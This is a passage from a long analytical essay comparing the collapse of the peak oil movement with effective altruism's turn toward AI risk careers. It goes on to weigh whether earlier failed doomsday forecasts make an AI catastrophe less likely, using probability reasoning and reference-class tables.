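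The energy writer Chris Nelder made some of the movement's clearest forecasts in *Peak oil isn't dead; it just smells that way*, published by SmartPlanet in July 2013. He wrote that the United States would never overtake Saudi Arabia in oil production and that world output would almost certainly begin to fall before 2020. In February 2026 Saudi Arabia produced 10.5 million barrels a day, well below US production. World supply rose from about 91 million barrels a day when Nelder wrote to about 108 million in October 2025.

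The movement's main mistake was underestimating U. EnergyWire reported that peak oil advocates had once put it at around 2 trillion barrels, while many analysts in 2013 were becoming comfortable with 3.5 or 4 trillion. Jason Bordoff of Columbia University told EnergyWire that recoverable reserves had grown from 1 trillion barrels in 1995 to 1.7 trillion in 2013. The world had used about half a trillion barrels in those years, so companies and governments must have added about 1.2 trillion to their estimates. Part of the increase was heavy oil in Canada and Venezuela, which geologists had long known about but which became worth counting only when prices rose.

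Nelder answers that scarcity had raised the price of oil and the high price had paid for the shale wells. He is right, but economists had said the same thing, and most believers had expected the high price to bring economic collapse instead. Peak oil was therefore a failed forecast, not a disaster that the movement averted, because the drillers were seeking a profit and would have drilled even if ASPO had never existed. The forecasters' errors were also correlated, because many of them relied on the same few retired geologists, who treated the recoverable total as fixed by geology. In *A Farewell To The Oil Drum*, Big Gav recalls that writers in the movement concentrated on how much conventional oil remained to be found and gave far less attention to unconventional oil, efficiency and alternative fuels.

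### The Iran war of 2026

World oil supply did fall steeply in 2026, but because of a war. Fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran began in late February and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. Producers that could not export oil had to shut down wells. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that these shutdowns reduced production by 10.9 million barrels a day in May. Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency, which advises industrialised countries, called the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history.

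From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025 and reached $131 on 15 September, after attacks on a Saudi pipeline. That was below the 2008 record, even without adjusting for inflation. Tankers then began to get through by switching off their tracking signals, and supply recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day in October. The price was about $96 on 13 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

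The war provides some evidence about what an oil shortage would do, but not about when production will peak, since the oil is still in the ground and output rose as soon as ships could move. Nelder had estimated that ageing fields lose 3 to 3.8 million barrels a day each year. At that rate, the war removed as much oil as the world would lose in two to three years if nobody drilled new wells. American diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September, yet in October the EIA expected the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 2026, the same as in 2025.

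Believers could fairly reply that this shortage was temporary. Governments released a record amount of oil from emergency reserves, which would run out in a permanent decline, and buyers could plan for the Gulf to reopen. The United States also produces more oil than any other country, so it is a poor guide to how importers with less money coped. Still, world oil use was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than a year before, and industrial society did not collapse. Anyone who predicts collapse from a decline of a few percent a year has to explain why a sudden loss of 7 or 8% did not cause one.

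### What the forecasters got right

Campbell and Laherrère made a narrower forecast than the movement that followed them, and it has held up much better. Jeffrey Brown, a geoscientist who still defended peak oil in 2013, calculated for EnergyWire that world crude output rose only from 73.8 million barrels a day in 2005 to 75.5 million in 2012, although the price had doubled. Fracking in the United States had added about 2 million barrels a day by then, so output from all other sources had fallen slightly. The International Energy Agency later judged that conventional crude output had peaked in 2008, within the ten years Campbell and Laherrère had forecast.

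They were also right that the cheap oil of the 1990s would not last. Nelder notes that optimists in the early 2000s promised a return to $20 or $30 a barrel and output of 120 million barrels a day. Output has never come close to that level, and prices have fallen that low only briefly, as in early 2016 and the spring of 2020. But after inflation, the long-run price increase was modest. Brent averaged $69 in 2025, or about $37 in 2000 dollars, compared with about $28 in 2000.

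Members of the peak oil movement stored food and changed jobs because they expected the total supply of fuel to fall. Whether conventional oil has peaked matters a great deal to geologists, but much less to drivers, who can't tell whether their petrol came from shale. Big Gav, who shared the movement's concern for years, concedes that although the predictions can be defended by qualifying them, total supply and price are what matter.

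### Why The Oil Drum closed

On 3 July 2013 The Oil Drum announced that it would stop publishing. Its board cited the cost of running the site and a "scarcity of new content caused by a dwindling number of contributors". Reason's critical article *Peak Oil Peters Out* quotes and endorses a financial news site's suggestion that record North American production had made a peak oil website too hard to maintain.

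Former contributors deny that fracking caused the site to close. Big Gav had stopped writing after two job changes, two house moves, a divorce and having children, and had also grown tired of the subject after more than five years. The peak oil blogs that Big Gav knew in 2004 had all stopped publishing, but so had Big Gav's favourite blogs on other topics. Nelder adds that investors and oil companies had begun to hire the best analysts, and that freelance writers like himself had moved to publications that paid them.

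These accounts plausibly explain why people left, but not why so few others took their place. Volunteers burn out in every movement, and growing movements replace them. Nelder admits that visits to the site had fallen, and he attributes this to the public getting used to expensive fuel. Oil still cost more than $100 a barrel in July 2013, so the closure can't have been a reaction to cheap oil. In Kemp's figures from an archive of British websites, references to peak oil rose to 115,000 in 2010 and fell to 42,000 by 2012. Most likely, newcomers no longer saw the subject as urgent because five years had passed since the price spike without the predicted decline in output.

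EnergyWire tried for several weeks in early 2013 to reach the movement's founders, including Campbell and Laherrère, but its messages went unanswered and it found telephones disconnected. It concluded that many had vanished or changed their views, which was too hasty at least in Laherrère's case. He published a new forecast on The Oil Drum before the site closed, predicting that world output of all liquid fuels would peak before 2020.

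### Greer's account of the failure

John Michael Greer, who had blogged about peak oil since 2006, looked back on the movement's decline in Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2016). He accepts that its predictions were wrong. Most members had assumed that geology would determine how fast companies extracted the remaining oil, but high prices brought in new sources and reduced demand, and low prices then did the reverse. Still, he doesn't think wrong predictions are enough to destroy a movement, since economists and political commentators survive them all the time.

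In his view, the main damage came from plans that only made sense if the predictions were right. ASPO-USA opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before it had long-term funding, because it expected politicians to need its advice soon. Transition Towns tried to get local governments to adopt plans that would be ready when the shortage became obvious. Neither had decided what to do if the shortage didn't come. Members also neglected to win over the public because they expected events to do it, and they didn't change their approach when the oil price collapsed in 2008.

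Greer has a stake in this account. It makes him look wise, because he had warned about the economics in 2007, and he still believed in 2016 that industrial society was in a long decline. But the details fit earlier cases such as the Catholic Apostolic Church, which also made no plans beyond its deadline. A movement can protect itself by choosing some projects that would be worth doing even if the forecast were wrong, as Sinding's family planning work was.

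His complaint about funding is less convincing. He thinks rich donors make the causes they fund less radical, and that movements should rely on their own members. But by his account, the Post Carbon Institute got money from wealthy donors and survived, while ASPO-USA, which as far as he knew never got any, was nearly defunct by 2016.

### Where the activists went

The organisations that lasted did so by widening their subject. The Post Carbon Institute took over Energy Bulletin, a peak oil news site, and renamed it Resilience.org. Greer complains that both then drifted into general environmentalism. The American branch of Transition was still active in 2016, though Greer thought it had got stuck. *Exploring the limits of peak oil* (Bettini and Karaliotas, 2013) describes how Transition and the degrowth movement, which wants rich economies to shrink, had used warnings about peak oil to promote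 larger changes they wanted. Groups like these could drop the warnings and still pursue those changes.

Several writers moved to related subjects where their knowledge was still useful. Nelder turned to energy efficiency, transport and the switch to renewable power, and later presented a podcast about the energy transition. Big Gav had already become more interested in clean energy than in oil. Others stayed focused on peak oil. Ron Patterson, a regular at The Oil Drum, started a blog called Peak Oil Barrel, and Heinberg kept writing and speaking. According to Energy Skeptic, many activists joined local food and cycling groups, where they avoided mentioning peak oil because it frightened people. Nobody has counted how many people made each choice.

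The Oil Drum's contributors were volunteers, so leaving was easier for them than it would have been for people whose pay depended on the forecast. They could also earn more from investors and publishers with what they had learned about energy data than they ever had at the site. A few activists stood by the forecast. Ron Swenson, a member of ASPO-USA who ran a peak oil website, told EnergyWire that the growth in American production was a "little blip" of two or three more years at most, and accused academics at Harvard, Stanford and MIT of taking money from energy companies to say otherwise.

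### Peak oil and climate campaigning

Climate campaigners and peak oil activists both wanted the world to stop depending on oil, and some politicians had used their arguments together. But the arguments conflict, because a world that is running short of oil will burn less of it anyway. Once shale had made oil plentiful, the climate campaign became more urgent, and campaigners at groups such as 350.org and the Carbon Tracker Initiative argued that there was far too much oil. The International Energy Agency estimated that two-thirds of the world's known coal, oil and gas had to stay in the ground to limit warming to 2 degrees.

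In 2013 Eddie Scher of the Sierra Club told EnergyWire that the dispute about the peak didn't really matter, because the atmosphere was nearing its own limit. Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, another large American environmental group, said he had never found peak oil very plausible. That was easy to say by then, but Resilience's *Apocalypse always*, which defends the movement, also describes many environmentalists as dismissive of peak oil.

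No study seems to have measured whether the failed forecast hurt climate campaigners. Reason's article treats it as proof that followers of Malthus will always be wrong, and climate activists often face the same charge. But hundreds of thousands of people joined a climate march in New York in September 2014, little more than a year after The Oil Drum closed, and millions took part in school strikes in 2019. Any damage was too small to show in these turnouts. Family planning had been much more exposed, because it had accepted the population movement's money and worked through many of the same officials. Climate groups had never depended on ASPO-USA for money or officials, and ASPO-USA had raised only $160,000 in total by 2007.

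## How AI risk became the main career advice of one community

Effective altruism (EA) began with causes whose results donors could measure. Early members paid for malaria nets and deworming, and some took high-paying jobs to give more away. Unlike the peak oil movement, which formed around its forecast, EA already had money and several causes before most of its members paid much attention to AI. Its shift towards AI is easiest to follow in the advice of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that Benjamin Todd co-founded to help people find careers that do good.

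### How AI came to rank first

When the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism (EA) conference in 2015, he thought of effective altruists as people who bought bed nets and campaigned against cages for hens. He recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) that most of his conversations there were about AI risk. He warned in *Vox* that worry about a technology that didn't yet exist might divert the movement from people and animals it could help.

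Todd drew the opposite conclusion at about the same time. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says three events made it a good moment to start working on AI: the founding of OpenAI, the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The organisation has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Todd himself kept building EA as a whole for some years, because he was still very uncertain about AI and a community with a general interest in doing good could move to another cause later.

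By 2019 some members thought the advice had become too narrow. Forum user EarlyVelcro (2019) complained in *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* that the site's main article mentioned climate change, nuclear war, poverty and animal welfare only to dismiss them. Todd replied that only two of the organisation's nine priority careers were directly about AI safety. Another staff member expected AI to take up a smaller share of the content over the next few years.

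In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed 17 career paths, nine of them under the heading of AI. This list isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it is a website menu and may include lower priorities. The same menu still included factory farming, global health and climate change among its seven "core problems".

### The decision of 2025

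80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put its new effort into helping people work on problems raised by the arrival of AGI. It still included pandemics in this work where AI made them more dangerous. It kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs in other areas, but it set a higher bar for those jobs and planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI.

80,000 Hours chose to focus on AI mainly because its staff thought AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. They cited the combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of how far companies could scale up their models, the views of people inside those companies, and a review of the arguments by a researcher who was about to join 80,000 Hours. These sources probably overlap, since people who forecast on Metaculus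 can read Epoch's work and listen to the same insiders, so all four could share the same error. The staff also thought that people could still influence laws and norms for AI, and that 80,000 Hours had too few staff to cover AI well while also covering other subjects.

They acknowledged that they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and promised to work out what signs would show that the strategy was failing. This was better than the position of Steve Andrews of the peak oil group ASPO-USA, who had not mentioned any evidence that would make him close the group down for being wrong. But they didn't specify a test, and they warned that the threshold for changing course would be fairly high.

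### Advice for three possible futures

In the 2026 interview, Todd plans for three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, scaling becomes too expensive, current methods stop yielding improvements, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

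Todd thinks many young people should not act as if AGI will arrive by 2030. A new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. Some people argue that everyone should act as if AGI will come that early, because the world would then be least prepared and each person helping would make the most difference.

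Todd tells established people to concentrate more on the faster scenario and younger people to build skills, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 40% chance that it comes in the early 2030s. If she starts work now, she contributes 1 unit of good in the slower scenario and k units in the faster one, where k measures how much more each helper matters if AGI comes sooner. If she trains first, she misses the faster scenario but contributes 10 units in the slower one. Training is then worth 0.4 × 10, or 4 units on average, while starting now is worth 0.3k + 0.4, so starting now is better only if k is above 12. For an experienced professional who would become only twice as useful with more training, k has to exceed only about 1.3.

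The calculation leaves out the long plateau, in which the student may need another use for her training. Todd addresses that case in *Why AGI could be here soon*, an 80,000 Hours primer from around early 2025, where he advises everyone to have a backup plan. He argues that five years spent learning about AI probably won't set anyone back, because AI will matter a great deal even without AGI. His argument is more convincing for a programmer or security specialist than for someone whose only experience is campaigning about AI risk.

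More people can also now follow the advice. EarlyVelcro had objected that 99.9% of the population could not do safety research. By 2026 Todd could cite surveys in which organisations reported shortages of managers, accountants, recruiters and people who could write for the public.

### How much EA has staked

Todd's primer puts the number of people working full time on AI risks at "only a few thousand", compared with millions in fields such as international development and climate change. Forum user Mjreard, defending the focus on AI in the comments on Bouchard's December 2025 post, put EA's own resources at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Both estimates could be right, since many people in AI safety don't belong to EA, but both are rough impressions.

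Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

The largest known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and about the end of 2025, or roughly $100 million a year. At that rate, it gave more in a day than the $160,000 that ASPO-USA had raised in total by 2007. But companies were on track to invest $650–700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Matthews. That is at least $6,500 for every dollar Coefficient Giving gave per year.

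80,000 Hours has clearly staked itself on AI. It is less clear that EA as a whole has, since that would mean committing most of its people, money and reputation. One critic of the 2025 decision cited the community's own survey, in which most members did not choose existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as their top cause. AI is only one part of that category. The shift toward AI is easier to see than its total share of EA. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, observes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities.

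AI safety also depends on EA far more than most other causes do. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, points out that EA makes up a small part of all work on global health and animal welfare but dominates AI safety. If EA donors changed their minds, AI safety could lose most of its independent funding, while malaria charities would lose only some of their supporters. AI safety researchers and funders also live in a few cities and are often friends, colleagues or couples. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the popularity of research that tries to explain the inner workings of AI models.

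### Three claims in one forecast

The case for these careers combines three claims. Very capable AI will arrive soon, people will have a serious chance of losing control of it, and work done now will lower that chance. Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, makes the argument for 80,000 Hours in five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most valuable fields.
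2. This could transform society as deeply as farming or industry did.
3. The change could be very fast, especially if AI systems improve AI.
4. It would bring major dangers, including threats to humanity's survival.
5. Work on those dangers is useful, and too few people are doing it.

Most of this is about what AI will be able to do. The danger first comes up in step four, and the value of a career in step five.

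The claims multiply, so a weak one limits the whole case. Suppose there is a 50% chance of very capable AI within ten years, a 10% chance that people then lose control of it, and enough safety work to cut that danger by a tenth. The work lowers the overall risk by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or half a percentage point. Becoming certain that capable AI is coming would double the benefit, to one point. But if the safety work achieves nothing, the benefit is zero however soon AI arrives. (The 10% matches an estimate by a safety researcher in the 2019 forum discussion, who called it far from robust.)

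People inside the community also have doubts about how useful the work is. Todd writes in his primer that it is "extremely hard to know" whether a given action makes things better or worse. A commenter on Bouchard's post noted that EA donors had supported both a charity that turned into a commercial AI developer and lobbyists who want to pause AI. The two gifts could hardly both have been good for safety, and both could have been mistakes.

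Forecasts of what AI can do have a track record, but nobody can yet check forecasts of losing control of AI against outcomes, or measure how much safety work has reduced the danger.

### The record on capabilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts in October. Some came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

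| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most of the panel) | reached in April 2026 |
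| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd predicted scores on the first two tests that were well above the average forecast but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd also made at least one forecast that now looks high, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

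Todd has a stake in this result because he spent 15 years at the organisation that recommends these careers. He also chose which forecasts to include. But he published his errors, and other people measured the outcomes, which are test scores and revenues.

Some forecasters in the same circles predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* was a detailed scenario in which the automation of AI research led to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

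Matthews retracted his 2015 criticism in April 2026. He was impressed by the later careers of people he had met at the conference, who he had thought were making a bad bet. Chris Olah helped found a field of research and Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research. These careers are remarkable, but Matthews was recalling people who became prominent, and it is harder to remember those who made the same bet and achieved little. He also now works for Coefficient Giving.

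He concedes that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI and says he now trusts this group's predictions much more, but he doesn't say that he should have accepted their exact view of the danger. In the forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter who had once thought AI would come to nothing made the same distinction, writing that the safety community had been right about progress but that whether it had changed the risk was a different debate. Ehrlich, too, was right that the world's population was growing fast, but wrong about the famine he expected.

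Fast progress so far doesn't prove that current methods will lead to AGI. Bouchard cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Todd found that AI experts had expected recent progress to be slower than it was, which is a reason to give their doubts less weight. The survey question covered only current approaches, so an expert who answered "unlikely" could still expect AGI to come soon by another route. Mjreard added that many people who call something unlikely still give it more than a 10% chance.

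Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviews the evidence up to July for 80,000 Hours. He shortened his estimate of the time to AGI by about a year, mainly because AI agents had become useful and revenue had grown very quickly. He was less impressed by AI's handling of messy real-world work. An AI manager at a Stockholm café had hired staff and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. He was also a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, though Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of open problems.

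Supporters of AI risk careers disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would go through an explosion in its abilities and beat every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance and expects full automation around 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away and wants people to plan for a broad range of dates.

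### The argument inside EA

Critics of the 2025 decision thought EA was committing too heavily to one cause. One of them, who worked on AI full time, argued that central organisations should leave room for doubt about which cause matters most. This critic added that about 30% of members said in the community survey that they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on their top cause. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, answered that people should act on their beliefs when the evidence changes, but conceded that the decision could damage EA in the long run by "eating the seed corn". Todd had once valued EA because its members could switch causes, and they can do that only if some of them keep studying the alternatives.

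Defenders reply that so few people work on AI risk that moving a few hundred more into it takes little from other causes. 80,000 Hours also named other advisers, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. These points answer the critics only in part, because the 80,000 Hours newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers and the staff admitted that other causes would now get less attention. They suggested that somebody start a new organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security unrelated to AI.

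Bouchard hoped that the bursting of an AI investment bubble would make members reconsider. Part of the argument, written in December 2025, was that AI had little practical or financial value for businesses, but by May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Wiblin. A crash would also be a poor test of the forecast, since internet use kept growing every year after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

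If AI companies lost most of their value, EA could still lose money and credibility at the same time. Bouchard expected its funding to survive a crash, but MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth depends on those companies.

Mjreard argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade justifies the bet, because hardly anyone else is doing effective work on it. Another commenter, Arepo, objected that this depends on what the same people could do about other dangers, such as nuclear war, and on whether their work on AI helps. Arepo is right that 10% is not enough by itself, since a small chance can justify a large effort only after a comparison with the alternatives.

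MacAskill proposes that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade into AI safety or retreat to its original causes. This would include work on the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space. About 15% of members would at first work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. EA would keep global health and farm animals among its causes.

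This would protect EA against having chosen the wrong problem within AI. It would offer much less protection if AGI is far away, because most of the new causes depend on AGI arriving fairly soon. MacAskill accepts that AGI may not come within ten years, and says that an ideal EA movement could cope with that. He treats his own focus on AI as a plan for the next five years, after which he will reconsider it based on the state of the world.

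## Do past false alarms make AI catastrophe less likely?

Many people outside EA think its forecast about AI deserves little attention because so many earlier predictions of disaster failed. The argument became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

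### The comparison with earlier alarms

The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed Coxon's words next to quotations from Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. It also included President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) likewise described the history of technology as littered with apocalyptic warnings.

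Lists like these are often careless about what the forecasters said. The claim attributed to Thunberg is that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. That sets a deadline for acting but no date for extinction, so it can't have been proved wrong yet. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but thinks Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualify him to describe what people there think.

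Archie McKenzie had made a fuller comparison with Ehrlich in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). McKenzie was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings started much of the organised concern about AI risk, and who had just written in *Time* that a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. McKenzie argues that Ehrlich ignored people's ability to innovate their way out of scarcity, and that Yudkowsky is just as wrong about technology. He also warns that governments acting on such fears can do great harm, as India and China did over population growth, and asks Yudkowsky for the latest date at which he would admit he was wrong.

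The comparison fails in one respect. Yudkowsky wants governments to track the chips used for AI and bomb rogue data centres, so he must believe governments could prevent the disaster. McKenzie quotes this proposal but still calls both men fatalists who think people can only wait for death.

Landau-Taylor makes a more careful version of this argument in an essay in Palladium. He argues that the public's appetite for stories of technological doom stays the same while the stories change. In his account, fear of nuclear winter replaced the fear that fallout would poison the whole planet, and global warming replaced industrial pollution after rich countries cleaned it up. Each time, he says, intellectuals showed that a disaster was possible in principle and then jumped to the claim that it was coming soon. He sees the same jump in forecasts about AI. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated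 in a 2020 report when AI would transform the world. She based the estimate on a path that she admitted was "relatively unrealistic", which she chose because it was simpler to analyse.

Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history is a reason to insist on a complete argument, and to expect interest in a prediction to fade after twenty or thirty years whether or not anyone has refuted it.

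The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, adds war to the list. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was heading for nuclear war and nothing could prevent it. Mueller finds today's forecasters more cagey, since those who gave extinction a 10% chance can say they were 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years.

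A single forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to test. A decade without extinction is 90% likely if the forecast is right and practically certain if there is no danger, so it would barely favour the sceptics. Forecasts of higher risk over shorter periods are easier to test. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those people intended) would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting havoc. If that were the true risk every year, the chance of avoiding such an outcome for five years would be only 33%.

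At least one member of the AI risk community has answered McKenzie's question about a date. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people seriously rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, but couldn't define "basically" precisely. Valentine suspected that the alarm was like a Shepard tone, which seems to keep rising but actually loops. AI has already advanced so much that 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025, but progress alone won't show that the danger is real.

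### One failure and a long list

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the failure of past fears to come true, such as those about coffee, is not evidence about AI. He could just as easily list dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To justify a general rule against alarms, someone would have to show that groundless alarms are more common than ignored ones, and Alexander doubted that anybody had done so. He also admitted to having liked an equally weak argument on his own side, based on the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

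Alexander's reply succeeds against a single example but is weaker against a long list, which may show a bias in how people come to raise alarms. If people mostly predict doom for reasons unrelated to real danger, another such prediction is weak evidence of danger. Freddie deBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* blames the temptation to believe that one lives in the most important time in history, and observes that everyone who predicts the end thinks earlier prophets were wrong and they are right. Wennerberg suspects that people also enjoy imagining an apocalypse.

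A bias toward raising alarms can at most cancel the evidence that an alarm would otherwise provide. If a smoke detector goes off whenever anyone makes toast, its alarm is no evidence of a fire, but it doesn't make a fire less likely either. Suppose that 2% of new technologies are dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. An alarm then raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 6%. If people also raise the alarm about 90% of the safe ones, the chance stays at 2%. It would fall below 2% only if safe technologies were more likely to cause alarm than dangerous ones.

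The list is therefore a reason to examine why people are worried rather than rely on how many are. It also weakens the argument for AI risk from expert concern, since many experts believed the population forecast too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander uses the survey as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence of the danger itself. Presenting a paper at an AI conference requires no skill in forecasting, and many of the researchers may have relied on the same few arguments, so their errors could be correlated.

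### Ten alarms and no catastrophe

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to turn a record like this into a probability. Suppose each alarm has the same unknown chance p of coming true, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If s out of n alarms have come true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary alarms to the record, one that came true and one that didn't. With ten alarms and no catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next alarm comes true is 1/12, or about 8%. The full calculation averages p, the unknown chance that an alarm comes true, over all its possible values, weighting each by (1 − p)¹⁰, the chance of ten failures in a row. The weighted total is 1/132 and the weights add up to 1/11, so the average is 1/12.

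This answer gives the sceptics little support, because 8% is close to the estimate from Hubinger that caused such alarm. It is also weak support for Hubinger's estimate, because it comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that the first alarm has a 50% chance of coming true. Someone who instead starts with an estimate of 1 in 100, held as firmly as if it came from a hundred real cases, would lower it only to 1 in 110 after ten false alarms.

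The answer also changes with the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University published a collection of 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, going back to 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none of those had come true. Hansen and Tickner, however, reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and found that about 29 were real risks and only four were confirmed false alarms.

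| Cases counted | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten alarms without a catastrophe | 0 of 10 | 8% (1 in 12) |
| Jensen and Chase's predictions in Montana | 0 of 20 | 5% (1 in 22) |
| Climate apocalypses whose dates had passed | 0 of 48 | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Ten alarms, one of them correct | 1 of 10 | 17% (1 in 6) |
| Supposed false alarms, leaving out unclear cases | about 29 of 33 | about 86% |

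None of the rows is right for AI. The last row counts any real risk, however small, as a success, and Cox would dispute some of the 29. The second and third rows treat each prediction as a separate test, but Jensen and Chase used much the same method twenty times, and climate forecasters often repeated one another. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21. Forty-eight such failures may reflect only a few independent mistakes.

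Counting failed predictions of apocalypse also leaves out accurate forecasts on the same subject. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from climate models published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the comparison accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Anyone who dismissed climate science because the 48 dates had passed would have overlooked these accurate projections.

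### Warnings that proved right

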